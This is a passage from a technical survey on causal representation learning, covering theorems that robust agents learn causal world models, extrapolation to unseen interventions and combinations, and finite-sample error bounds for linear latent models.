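$$\sigma^4\,B^4\,C^2\;\mathbb E_{\text{new}}\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s,v)}{p_{\text{train}}(s,v)}\Big\|^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the image noise, $B$ limits how sharply the latent factors can change with the image, and $C$ limits how sharply the label prediction can change with $s$. Halving the noise reduces the bound sixteenfold. A clear image shows what the object is, so the learner hardly needs to know which combinations are common. When the image is ambiguous, the learner relies on the training frequencies, which may be wrong in the new environment. The bound becomes infinite if the new environment produces combinations outside the training support.

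The assumptions are strong. The label probabilities must determine $s$ completely, so with two classes $s$ can only be a single number. When images have no noise, ordinary training with unlimited data already finds the same predictor on the training support, because the best guess for each image depends only on $s$. Separating $s$ from $v$ therefore improves prediction mainly when images are ambiguous or data are limited, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover the second case.

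## Whether robust generalisation requires a causal model

A predictor based on the causes of its target stays accurate under some distribution shifts that make other predictors fail, but a learner might be able to handle the same shifts without knowing those causes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that any agent that decides well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

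An agent here is anything that makes decisions based on what it observes, including a classifier. Its policy is the rule it follows, and utility is the score it tries to maximise. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy for the same conditions and its own.

### Three theorems

The environment consists of finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and includes all their common causes. The agent may observe only some of them. The shifts are local interventions, which replace each value $v$ of a variable with $f(v)$ regardless of the other variables, such as fixing the cube in place or moving it one step to the left. Richens and Everitt choose local interventions because they make sense in any causal graph, whereas making the cube depend on the marble would create a cycle if the cube already pushes the marble. A mixture carries out one of several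 local interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

1. Suppose we know an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, these policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions are coincidences of measure zero, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its expected value.
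2. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate model. The errors in the conditional probabilities grow linearly in $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones.
3. In return, a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$ is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in $\varepsilon$. This works for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, so an agent that handles every shift in one task has the information it needs for other tasks too.

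### Reading the model from the agent's decisions

Suppose a screen hides a cube that is either near or far. The robot guesses which, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter knows this reward but not how the finger affects the cube. The experimenter can tell the robot about any intervention and see what it guesses.

When the finger is retracted, the robot guesses "near". So the probability $p$ that the cube is near must be at least ½, but one guess doesn't reveal its value. The experimenter therefore adds a second intervention that makes "near" wrong, in which someone places the cube far away. In the mixture, the cube follows the finger with probability $q$ and someone places it far away with probability $1-q$. The cube is then near with probability $qp$, and "near" becomes the better guess when this exceeds ½. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the robot's guess flips from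 "far" to "near" at

$$q^*=\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the flip comes at 5/7, then $p=0.7$. The flip point thus turns a series of yes-or-no decisions into a probability.

When the finger is extended, the robot guesses "far", so the experimenter mixes in cases where someone places the cube near. If the guess flips to "near" when the cases where no one places the cube fall to 5/9 of the mixture, the cube is far in 90% of those cases. This probability is different when the finger is not extended, and nothing else has changed, so there must be an arrow from finger to cube. In a larger graph, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed during this comparison, so that only a direct cause can make a difference.

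The same method works for variables further upstream. If the finger moves as usual and the flip now comes at 5/6, the cube is near with probability 0.4. Let $r$ be the probability that the finger is retracted. Then $0.7r+0.1(1-r)=0.4$, which gives $r=½$. The robot's guesses about the cube therefore let us work out how often the finger is retracted, even though the robot is not rewarded for knowing about the finger.

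The flip points 5/7 and 5/9 correspond to the probabilities in an example from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The paper describes a reward given only for guessing "far" when the cube is far, but its calculation fits a reward for any correct guess. Under the stated reward, "far" would never be the worse guess, so the robot would have no reason to switch guesses, and an observer would learn nothing from its decisions. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks by assuming that no single policy is optimal in all conditions.

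If the robot is allowed regret up to $\delta$, it can switch guesses at any point where their expected utilities differ by at most $\delta$. With $p=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate of $p$ can fall between 0.64 and 0.78. With $\delta=0.01$, the range shrinks to between 0.693 and 0.707. An arrow that changes the probability from 0.70 to 0.75 could therefore go undetected with $\delta=0.1$ but not with $\delta=0.01$.

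Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables, one of which causes the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They computed the agents from the true models, so the simulation tests how well the method recovers a causal model from a robust agent, but not whether training produces robust agents.

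### A consequence for learning

The theorems imply that a learner can't find robust policies if its data and assumptions don't determine the relevant causal arrows. Suppose the robot has learned the joint distribution of finger and cube from a single environment, and someone then holds the finger in the retracted position. If the finger moves the cube, the cube is near with probability 0.7. If the arrow runs from cube to finger, holding the finger has no effect on the cube, which is still near with probability 0.4. The best guess is "near" in the first case and "far" in the second. Even a robot that randomises its guess has a regret of at least 0.13 in one of the two cases.

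Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Earlier work on transferring causal knowledge between environments reached similar conclusions for learners whose assumptions all take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt's argument also covers learners that rely on other assumptions, as neural networks do. These other assumptions may still help a learner find the causal arrow, for example by limiting the form of the mechanisms.

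### How much the assumptions exclude

In the 2024 theorems, the decision must not affect the environment variables that influence the utility. This holds when an agent guesses where a cube is, but not when it pushes the cube, so the theorems leave out most of control and reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version without it, which they also apply to sequential tasks, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). In their earlier workshop paper, however, the agent must be optimal, and the algorithm doesn't recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision affects directly. For example, if the robot's decision moves the cube, the algorithm doesn't recover how the cube responds to that decision.

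The agent is also told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here, it also needs when it isn't told. This is a good argument when the agent adapts without further training. But an agent that learns by trial and error in every new environment could end up with low regret without knowing anything about the environments beforehand. Its final policies would still determine the causal model, but the information would have come from the new data. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses unknown shifts with an agent that already has a causal model and updates its beliefs about which shift has occurred. This shows how a causal model can help, but it doesn't show that one is necessary.

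The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions, which can produce any joint distribution of the environment variables. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

Low regret is also a stricter requirement than low worst-case error. In the earlier example with a finger, a cube and a marble, the finger-only predictor has the lowest worst-case error without modelling how the marble responds to the cube. An agent with low regret under every shift has to model that response, because it must use the marble whenever the marble is informative. So the theorems don't show that every predictor with a worst-case guarantee contains the whole causal model.

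Finally, Richens and Everitt's method takes the list of variables and the utility function as given. They call the variables latent because nobody needs to observe their values, but the experimenter in the example knew that the scene contained a finger and a cube, and could describe interventions on each. Suppose the experimenter had instead described shifts in terms of the finger's position and whether the cube is where the finger would normally put it. An agent that coped with all local interventions on those variables would yield a causal model of them, and the theorem doesn't determine which description is right. Causal representation learning starts without a list of variables, so a learner that has only pixels still needs the assumptions about mixing functions, environments or labels that identifiability theorems rely on.

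Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning, since it shows that strong robustness requires causal knowledge. The result is a fair reason to look for causal variables, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or show that a network trained on many environments will find them.

### A model in the policy

The theorems show that the policy and the model contain the same information, but they don't show whether the agent has a causal model or only behaves as if it had one. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy them, even if no part of it resembled a causal graph. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a forum post about what a theory of agents should prove, rejects results that show only "behavioral equivalence" because they don't establish internal structure. The post doesn't discuss Richens and Everitt's theorem,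 but the same objection applies to it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept this limit for a related theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They claim that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### New goals instead of new environments

The 2025 theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state, there are finitely many states, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of each transition with an error of at most

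$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=½$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.11 when $n=51$ and 0.05 when $n=201$.

The proof again uses the point at which an agent's choice changes. Suppose the robot will push the cube many times, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals: at most $k$ successful pushes, or more than $k$. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. The value of $k$ at which its choice changes is close to the expected number of successes, so it gives an estimate of the success probability of a single push.

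Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't usefully bound any transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, for example, any choice would be optimal.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

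This world model contains less than a causal graph. If the finger and the cube change within the same time step, their joint transition probabilities are generally compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between them. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal while the environment stays the same, but not to predict what happens when someone changes the finger's mechanism. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

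Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, agents that can achieve fewer kinds of goals, and environments that the agent only partly observes. For randomising agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below ½. Some such limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, always achieves at least half the best success rate, but its coin tosses give no information about $P$.

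### Predicting an agent from what it has already done

These theorems assume that an experimenter can see the agent's choices under every shift or for many goals. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour after deployment usually has records from only one or a few environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what can be inferred from such records in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

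In one medical example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and a second drug will later fix every patient's blood pressure at a certain level. In the records, 40% of patients have that level anyway. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so they contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage across the whole population. The records don't show what would happen to the other 60% at the new blood pressure. Treatment 1 could work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. Treatment 1's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer.

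If the new blood pressure had been more common in the records, the range would have been narrower, and the observer might have been able to rule out one treatment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. Records from more environments also narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that the mechanism behind blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment rules out either treatment.

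## Predicting unseen interventions and unseen combinations

Suppose a motor pushes the finger with a force between 0 and 10 newtons, and a learner has recovered the finger position exactly from the photographs. The learner still can't reliably predict where a push of 20 newtons would move the finger, because the data contain only weaker pushes. Even if it were given the position, it might not be able to predict where the cube would end up or what the photograph would look like, because the finger may never have been in that position during training.

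Identifiability theorems limit how the latent variables of two models that fit the same data can differ, but only at latent values that occur in the data. Outside that range the models can disagree, and Christiansen and colleagues proved that no predictor can guard against this if the functions can be any continuous functions. A guarantee for unseen conditions therefore needs a restriction that relates them to the conditions in the data. Different restrictions can give different predictions from the same data.

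### Interventions stronger than any in the data

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, restrict how an action moves the latent variables. Their model is

$$Z=MA+V,\qquad X=g(Z),\qquad Y=\ell(Z)+U.$$

Here $A$ is an action, such as a motor command, $Z$ contains the latent variables, $X$ is the photograph, and $Y$ is an outcome, such as how far the cube slides. The matrix $M$ is unknown, and $g$ and $\ell$ can be nonlinear. The noises $V$ and $U$ are independent of the action but may depend on each other, so a jolt to the table can affect the finger and the cube at once. The goal is to use data on $A$, $X$ and $Y$ to estimate the average outcome for an action $a^*$ outside the range in that data.

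Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that regressing the outcome on the action and extending the curve can fail. For example, let $Z=A+V$, where $V$ has the Laplace density $\tfrac12e^{-|v|}$, and let $h$ be any smooth, bounded curve with bounded derivatives. If the function from $Z$ to the outcome is $\ell=h-h''$, the average outcome of action $a$ is exactly $h(a)$. Two curves that agree for actions between −1 and 1 but differ elsewhere therefore fit regression data from that range equally well. The corresponding functions $\ell$ differ only at finger positions beyond ±1. The noise sometimes moves the finger there even when the command is between −1 and 1, so a learner that observes $Z$ can tell which function is right.

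With $Z$ visible, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Regress $Z$ on $A$. This gives $M$, and subtracting $MA$ from $Z$ gives the noise $V$.
2. Regress $Y$ on $Z$ and $V$ together, as a sum of a function of each:
$$\mathbb E[Y\mid Z=z,V=v]=\ell(z)+\lambda(v),\qquad \lambda(v)=\mathbb E[U\mid V=v].$$
The second function absorbs the effect of the jolts. The regression can separate the two because the same position occurs with different commands, and so with different noise.
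3. Average $\ell(Ma^*+V)$ over the noise.

Econometricians call this the control function approach. For example, let $V$ be standard normal, $\ell(z)=z^2$ and $U=V$. The second step gives $z^2+v$, and the third predicts an average outcome of $a^{*2}+1$, which is 26 for a command of 5, even if no command in the data exceeded 1. The prediction extrapolates in the action but not in the latent variable, because the noise has already produced every finger position.

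When the learner has only photographs, it must first find an encoder that recovers $Z$. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that a smooth encoder recovers $Z$ up to an affine map exactly when it is invertible on the photographs and its average output is an affine function of the action. In the example, the code $z^3$ fails the second condition because its average after action $a$ is $a^3+3a$.

The theorem's assumptions about the noise rule out other nonlinear codes too. Suppose some nonlinear code also had a linear average. After subtracting the matching affine function of $z$, the remainder would average to zero for every action in the training range. If the noise density is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, the average must then be zero for all actions. If the noise's characteristic function also has no zeros, the remainder itself must be zero. Gaussian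 noise meets both conditions, but Laplace noise fails the first because its density has a kink. With Gaussian noise, the outcome curve on a short range determines the whole curve, but only through its infinitely many derivatives, which can't be determined from a finite sample.

An affine code can mix the finger with the lamp. This mixing was a problem for a learner that had to separate causes from effects, but it is harmless here because the learner only sets $A$ and never intervenes on the finger directly, and the three steps give the same answer in every affine code. Saengkyongam and colleagues regard direct interventions on latent variables as ill-defined, and treat actions as the way to change them. An action may change all the latent variables at once, so the theorem doesn't require the single-variable interventions on which many causal results depend. It does require actions that vary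 continuously and have at least as many independent dimensions as there are latent variables.

In simulations with 1,000 observations and two or four latent variables, an autoencoder was trained with a penalty on nonlinear averages. A linear function of the learned code explained almost all the variance of the true variables once the actions had strong effects. Ordinary autoencoders did significantly worse. Further simulations tested the full procedure with $\ell(z)=-2z+10\sin z$ and 10,000 observations. When training actions lay between −1.2 and 1.2, the predictions were nearly perfect well outside that range, while a neural network that predicted $Y$ from $A$ failed there. With up to ten latent variables, the procedure did about as well as a version that used the true $Z$.

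All the simulated actions had exactly linear effects, so these tests don't show how common such effects are. If a real motor reaches its limit at a command of 2, predictions for a command of 5 will be wrong, and data from commands below 1 won't reveal the problem. Relying on noise also leaves very little data at distant positions. With standard normal noise and commands between −1 and 1, the finger goes beyond 5 in fewer than 4 of every 100,000 photographs. Half of the outcomes at a command of 5 are beyond 5, so in practice the learner must guess the shape of $\ell$ there.

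### New combinations of known interventions

A gene knockout, which switches a gene off, has no strength that could vary continuously. But biologists do want to know what happens when they switch off two genes at once, since there are far too many pairs to test them all. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that each knockout shifts the latent variables by a fixed amount and that the shifts add up:

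$$Z=Z^{\text{base}}+Wa,\qquad X=f(Z).$$

The label $a$ has a 1 for each gene that is off and a 0 for the others, and the columns of $W$ are the shifts. The theory assumes that $Z^{\text{base}}$ is Gaussian, that $f$ is smooth and invertible, and that the number of latent variables is known.

Adding effects in latent space is different from adding them in the measurements. Suppose switching off either of two genes halves a protein's level. Adding the two losses predicts that switching off both genes removes the protein completely. If the effects instead add on a logarithmic scale, a quarter of the protein remains. The right scale doesn't have to be specified in advance, because $f$ can be nonlinear, but it must be learned in training.

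By the first theorem, the data determine the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection if the observed shifts, relative to a reference condition, span the latent space. As in the theorem for labels, comparing log densities across conditions shows that the transition must be affine, and the fixed covariance then leaves only rotations and reflections.

A second theorem covers new labels. Let $a_0$ be the reference label and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ the other training labels. The data determine the distribution of measurements under a new label $a$ if $a-a_0$ is a linear combination of the differences $a_e-a_0$.

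Consider an example with two latent variables, where switching off genes 1, 2 and 3 shifts the latent variables by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively. The training data contain normal cells, cells without gene 1 and cells without gene 2. These data determine what happens to cells that lack both genes, because the vector that records which genes are off, (1, 1, 0), is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They also determine the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. Switching off gene 3 would produce the same distribution as the double knockout, but the data don't constrain its effect at all, because nothing in them connects the label "gene 3" with a shift of (1, 1).

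Prior knowledge can connect an unseen intervention to those seen in training. If an existing database describes each gene by a list of numbers, the learner can assume that a gene's shift is a linear function of its description. In one example from the paper, gene 3's description equals gene 1's plus a fifth of gene 2's. The model therefore makes a definite prediction of (1, 0.2), which is wrong if the true shift is (1, 1), as above.

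Von Kügelgen and colleagues built an autoencoder on this model and tested it on simulated data with two latent variables. When the new labels led to latent values similar to those in training, its predicted means were off by 0.012 on average, against 0.131 for linear regression on the measurements. When they led to latent values unlike those in training, the errors were 0.090 and 0.524. The theory applies equally to both cases, because a Gaussian can take any value. But a network trained on finite data has to generate measurements from latent values that were rare in training, and its predictions for these didn't fully match the true distribution.

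The advantage over linear regression disappeared on real cells. One dataset has about 88,600 leukaemia cells and 236 perturbations, which made genes more active instead of switching them off. Of these perturbations, 131 affect two genes at once. The method was trained on all the single perturbations and a quarter of the double ones. It predicted the remaining double perturbations better than earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as linear regression. On a second dataset, of immune cells, all the methods had similarly large squared errors, far above what a repeat of the experiment would give.

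Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect measurement noise, since the advantage also shrank in their simulations as noise increased. Interactions between genes could also explain the result. If gene 2 takes over when gene 1 fails, switching off either one changes little but switching off both changes a lot, which violates the assumption that shifts add up. The results on real cells don't distinguish between these explanations, and so far they give no evidence that nonlinear latent variables improve predictions of double perturbations.

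### New combinations of familiar values

Sometimes the learner knows the latent values of a new scene and only has to work out what the scene looks like. Suppose a pixel's brightness $f$ depends on two latent variables, and the training data contain

$$f(0,0)=1,\qquad f(1,0)=3,\qquad f(0,1)=4.$$

If the two effects add, then $f(1,1)=3+4-1=6$. With an interaction term $c\,z_1z_2$, it is $6+c$, and the data can't determine $c$ because the term is zero in all three observations. If the effects multiply, as lamp brightness and surface colour do, then $f(1,1)=3\cdot4=12$. All these functions agree on the training data and use the same latent variables.

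Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study the additive case in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. A decoder is the learned map from latent variables to images. An additive decoder produces one image for each block of latent variables, such as the variables for one object, and adds the images together. If the blocks' effects multiply instead, taking logarithms of the pixel values makes them additive.

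Additivity also helps to recover the variables. Suppose the true image is $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$, and a learned additive decoder with variables $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ reproduces every training image. Write each true variable as a function $z_i=v_i(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$. The learned image has no mixed second derivative, so

$$0=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[f_i''(z_i)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\hat z_2}+f_i'(z_i)\,\frac{\partial^2v_i}{\partial\hat z_1\,\partial\hat z_2}\right].$$

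Each $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ is a list with one number per pixel. If these four lists are linearly independent, all their coefficients must be zero, so $\partial v_i/\partial\hat z_1$ and $\partial v_i/\partial\hat z_2$ can't both be nonzero at the same point. Each true variable therefore depends locally on only one learned variable. The argument fails for a linear decoder, which has $f_i''=0$. It has to fail there, because linear mixing of Gaussian variables allows rotations.

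This works with a single unlabelled dataset, and the latent variables may cause one another. The learner must know the number of variables and how to group them into blocks. Each block must produce a different image for each of its values. The training support must be connected, because otherwise $\hat z_1$ could represent the finger in one region and the lamp in another.

The learned decoder is then correct for every combination of values that the blocks took separately in training, which Lachapelle and colleagues call Cartesian-product extrapolation. They stress that recovering the variables isn't enough without a restriction like this on the decoder.

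To test this, the researchers trained decoders on images of two balls at different heights, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. On the omitted images, the rank correlation between learned and true heights averaged 0.90 for additive decoders and 0.74 for unrestricted ones. Only the additive decoders could draw both balls in the upper half. However, additive decoders can't represent one ball partly hiding another, because the overlapping pixels show only the front ball, not a sum of the two. The researchers removed all images with such overlap from a harder test in which the balls also moved sideways. The theorem also doesn't rule out physically impossible combinations, such as two solid balls in the same place.

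Other work restricts interactions differently. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes models by Wiedemer and colleagues and by Brady and colleagues in which each concept affects its own region of the image, and a later model by Brady and colleagues that also allows second-order polynomial interactions. Limited interactions can be learned if the training data include some combinations. In the pixel example, suppose each variable's own effect is linear and the only interaction is $c\,z_1z_2$. The additive part at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is 3.5, so observing $f(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=4$ gives $c=2$, and the prediction for $f(1,1)$ becomes 8.

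Kong and colleagues instead allow interactions of any form, provided they occurred in another context. Suppose the training images show peacocks, and chickens eating rice, but no peacock eating rice. In their model, broad concepts such as "peacock" produce more specific ones such as "beak" and "tail", which produce the image. The new combination is predictable if, for every latent variable, the values its direct causes take in the new scene occurred together in some training combination. Different variables can rely on different training images, so the beak's contact with rice can come from the chicken and the tail from the peacock. This condition is easier to meet when variables have few direct causes. It fails if peacocks hold their beaks in a way that chickens never do.

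### Training objectives in image generators

Large image generators don't have additive decoders, yet some can produce combinations that were missing from their training data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared two common types of generator. DiT, a diffusion model, predicts continuous values. MaskGIT divides an image into patches and predicts which entry in a fixed list of codes belongs to each hidden patch. In one test, both models were trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. DiT generated convincing faces with the missing combinations, while MaskGIT's were often badly distorted.

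To find the reason, they changed one design choice at a time. How the models compressed images beforehand and whether patches were hidden during training made little difference. Replacing MaskGIT's choice among codes with a prediction of continuous values helped most, and then changing to a diffusion objective helped less. Training MaskGIT to also predict its own continuous internal representations recovered part of the missing ability.

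When the experimenters left out each factor's label 10% of the time during training, the models typically failed on new combinations, even if they received every label at test time. With missing labels, a model has to infer some factors from the images alone, which often don't determine them.

There is less evidence outside controlled images. In a test on driving videos, two combinations of time of day and turning direction were left out of training. The continuous model matched these combinations 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as the discrete model, but both had modest accuracy. In a card game that required combining two rules, a language model solved 12.3% of problems when it reasoned with continuous internal states and 4.9% when it reasoned in words.

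Farid and colleagues can only speculate about why continuous objectives help. Different completions of the missing combinations fit the training data equally well, so the benefit must come from the models and how they learn. Continuous objectives tended to help in the settings tested, but unlike additive decoders, the generators have no guarantee about which combinations they will get right.

### A general criterion

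Yi and colleagues give a condition for extrapolation that covers many of these cases. Their concept modulation models describe each condition by an attribute $a$, such as an environment, a dose or a list of genes that are off. The attribute determines the distribution of the latent variables, and a mixing function that is the same for all attributes turns the latent variables into observations. Relative to a reference attribute $a_0$, the attribute potential is

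$$\Delta_a(z)=\log p(z\mid a)-\log p(z\mid a_0).$$

Suppose two models give the same distribution of observations for every training attribute, including $a_0$, and let $T$ be the transition from the first model's latent variables to the second's. The theorem states that the models also agree for a new attribute $a$ exactly when

$$\hat\Delta_a(T(z))=\Delta_a(z)$$

for almost every $z$, where $\hat\Delta_a$ is the second model's potential. For the training attributes this identity already holds. The mixing functions don't change with the attribute, and the transition already matches the two latent distributions at $a_0$. It therefore matches them at $a$ too if and only if the change from $a_0$ to $a$ is the same in both models.

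The earlier example with independent Gaussian finger and lamp values shows how this works. When both variances rise from 1 to 2, the potential is

$$\Delta(z)=\tfrac14(z_1^2+z_2^2)+\text{constant}.$$

A 45-degree rotation doesn't change this. If each model's own variables have variances of 9 and 1, the true potential is $\tfrac49z_1^2$ plus a constant, but the rotated model's is $\tfrac29(z_1+z_2)^2$ plus the same constant. The identity fails, which is why the two models made different predictions. If both variances are 5 instead, the potential again depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, and the models agree. So a learner can predict this new environment correctly without knowing which variables are the real ones.

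The criterion also applies to the linear Gaussian models of Buchholz and colleagues. When two interventions change different mechanisms, the potential for carrying out both is the sum of their separate potentials. In the example where the finger pushes the cube, the baseline log density is $-z_1^2+z_1z_2-\tfrac12z_2^2$ plus a constant. Moving the finger more widely adds $\tfrac38z_1^2$, and dropping the cube at random spots adds $\tfrac12z_1^2-z_1z_2$. With both changes, the log density is

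$$-\tfrac18z_1^2-\tfrac12z_2^2+\text{constant}.$$

This describes independent positions with variances 4 and 1, which is the correct result. The same addition works directly on photographs:

$$p^{\text{both}}(x)=\frac{p^{\text{finger}}(x)\;p^{\text{cube}}(x)}{p^{\text{baseline}}(x)}.$$

So someone who can estimate these three densities can predict the effect of the combined intervention without recovering any latent variable. They only need to know that the two interventions change different mechanisms and that carrying out one doesn't alter the other.

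Yi and colleagues also consider perturbations that interact. Suppose there are ten possible perturbations, and the log density of the latent variables is a sum of one term per perturbation and one per pair, apart from a normalising constant. The reference condition, the ten single perturbations and the 45 pairs determine the distribution of observations for all 1,024 combinations. If there are no pairwise terms, the reference condition and the single perturbations are enough. The shifts in the gene model are a special case, because shifting the mean of a Gaussian adds a linear function to its log density.

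The theorem's condition is necessary and sufficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. If the model class lets an unseen attribute have any latent distribution, one can always change a model's prediction for that attribute without changing its fit to the training data. The criterion shows what an additional assumption must achieve, but the assumption itself, such as the absence of three-way interactions, must come from elsewhere. The theorem also requires every attribute to allow the same latent values, so it doesn't cover an intervention that fixes the cube at one position, or a lamp that becomes brighter than it ever was in training.

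### When only some variables leave their familiar range

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, study when a learner can classify a single photograph from outside the training support, rather than how to predict the effects of a new condition. For example, a cube may still be recognisable under a lamp brighter than any in training. In their model, a latent block $c$ determines the label and stays within its training range, while another block $s$ moves outside its own. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible but needs no particular form, such as additivity. Their conditions depend on how many pixels $s$ affects.

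If $s$ can affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, the theorem requires $c$ to have finitely many values, such as "cat" and "dog". Let $D$ be the smallest distance between images of the right class and images of any other class at the edge of the training support, and let $J$ limit how fast an image can change as the latent variables change. The learner can identify the class if the new value of $s$ lies within

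$$\frac{D}{2J}$$

of the training support. A shift of this size moves the image less than halfway towards another class, or at most exactly halfway. With $D=10$ and $J=2$, for example, $s$ can move 2.5 units. For this argument to work, $J$ must also hold between the training support and the new photograph, where the learner has no data to check it.

If $s$ affects only some of the pixels, it can move any distance, as when a cow appears in front of a lunar landscape. The pixels that $s$ does not affect must be enough to determine $c$, which rules out a smudge that turns a 7 into a 1. They must also depend on one another strongly enough for the learner to tell that they belong together. Finally, either $c$ and $s$ must affect separate pixels, or $s$ must affect no more pixels than it has dimensions. The second option is very restrictive, since a background covering thousands of pixels would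 need an $s$ with thousands of dimensions.

Kong and colleagues call this second case a sparse shift, meaning that few pixels change. Schölkopf and colleagues use "sparse" for a shift that changes few mechanisms, which would include replacing the lamp, since that changes only one. But a new lamp can change every pixel, so here the shift counts as dense, and the guarantee covers only a limited change in brightness.

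In simulations with two classes, their method correctly classified 69% to 78% of the new points, while a model trained only on the original data did little better than chance. Each figure comes from only 50 test points, so it could easily be off by six percentage points. Accuracy didn't clearly fall as the dense shifts grew, although the theorem's guarantee holds only up to a fixed distance. They then used the theory to modify an existing method that adapts an image classifier to each test image. On photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, the modified method was more accurate for 12 kinds, including noise, frost and fog, but less accurate for three kinds of blur.

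## Finite data, approximate recovery and wrong assumptions

Identifiability theorems assume a perfect fit to unlimited data. A real learner has a limited number of photographs, so it can only estimate the data distribution roughly. Training produces a model that fits well but not perfectly. A real camera and table are also unlikely to satisfy every assumption exactly. Theorists have studied limited data mainly for linear models, and they know less about imperfect fits and wrong assumptions.

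### Error rates for a linear model

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove error bounds for a linear structural causal model with linear mixing and no measurement noise. There are $d$ latent variables, $p$ sensors and $n$ observations in total. Each intervention holds a set of latent variables constant, and the learner isn't told which ones. For any two latent variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

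Every latent variable must still be clamped at least once, but one environment can clamp many of them. Besides the baseline, 4 environments are enough for up to 6 latent variables, and 10 are enough for up to 252. In general, the number of environments needs to grow only like $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of latent variables. Even a learner that could see the variables and knew which ones each environment clamped would need that many.

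Suppose several sensors respond to a finger, a cube and a lamp. If someone clamps the finger, the readings vary only within the plane spanned by the effects of the cube and the lamp on the sensors. If someone clamps the cube instead, the plane is spanned by the effects of the finger and the lamp. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of the lamp's column in the mixing matrix. The learner can also work out which variables were clamped, even if it isn't told, because the dimension of the intersection across any set of environments is the number of variables that stayed free in all of them.

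To find the arrows, the learner needs two versions of the baseline with the same causal coefficients but different noise variances. As in the earlier linear example with finger and lamp, the ratio of the two variances must differ from variable to variable. The learner then finds the noise terms by looking for combinations of latent variables that are uncorrelated in both versions. In the finger and cube example, the noise terms are $Z_1$ and $Z_2-Z_1$. The cube's noise term, $Z_2-Z_1$, includes the finger variable $Z_1$, so there is an arrow from finger to cube.

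Let $r$ be the largest number of variables left free by any intervention. With probability at least $1-1/(pn)$, the error in the estimated mixing matrix $\hat B$ satisfies

$$\min_D\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert\hat B-BD\rVert_F\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

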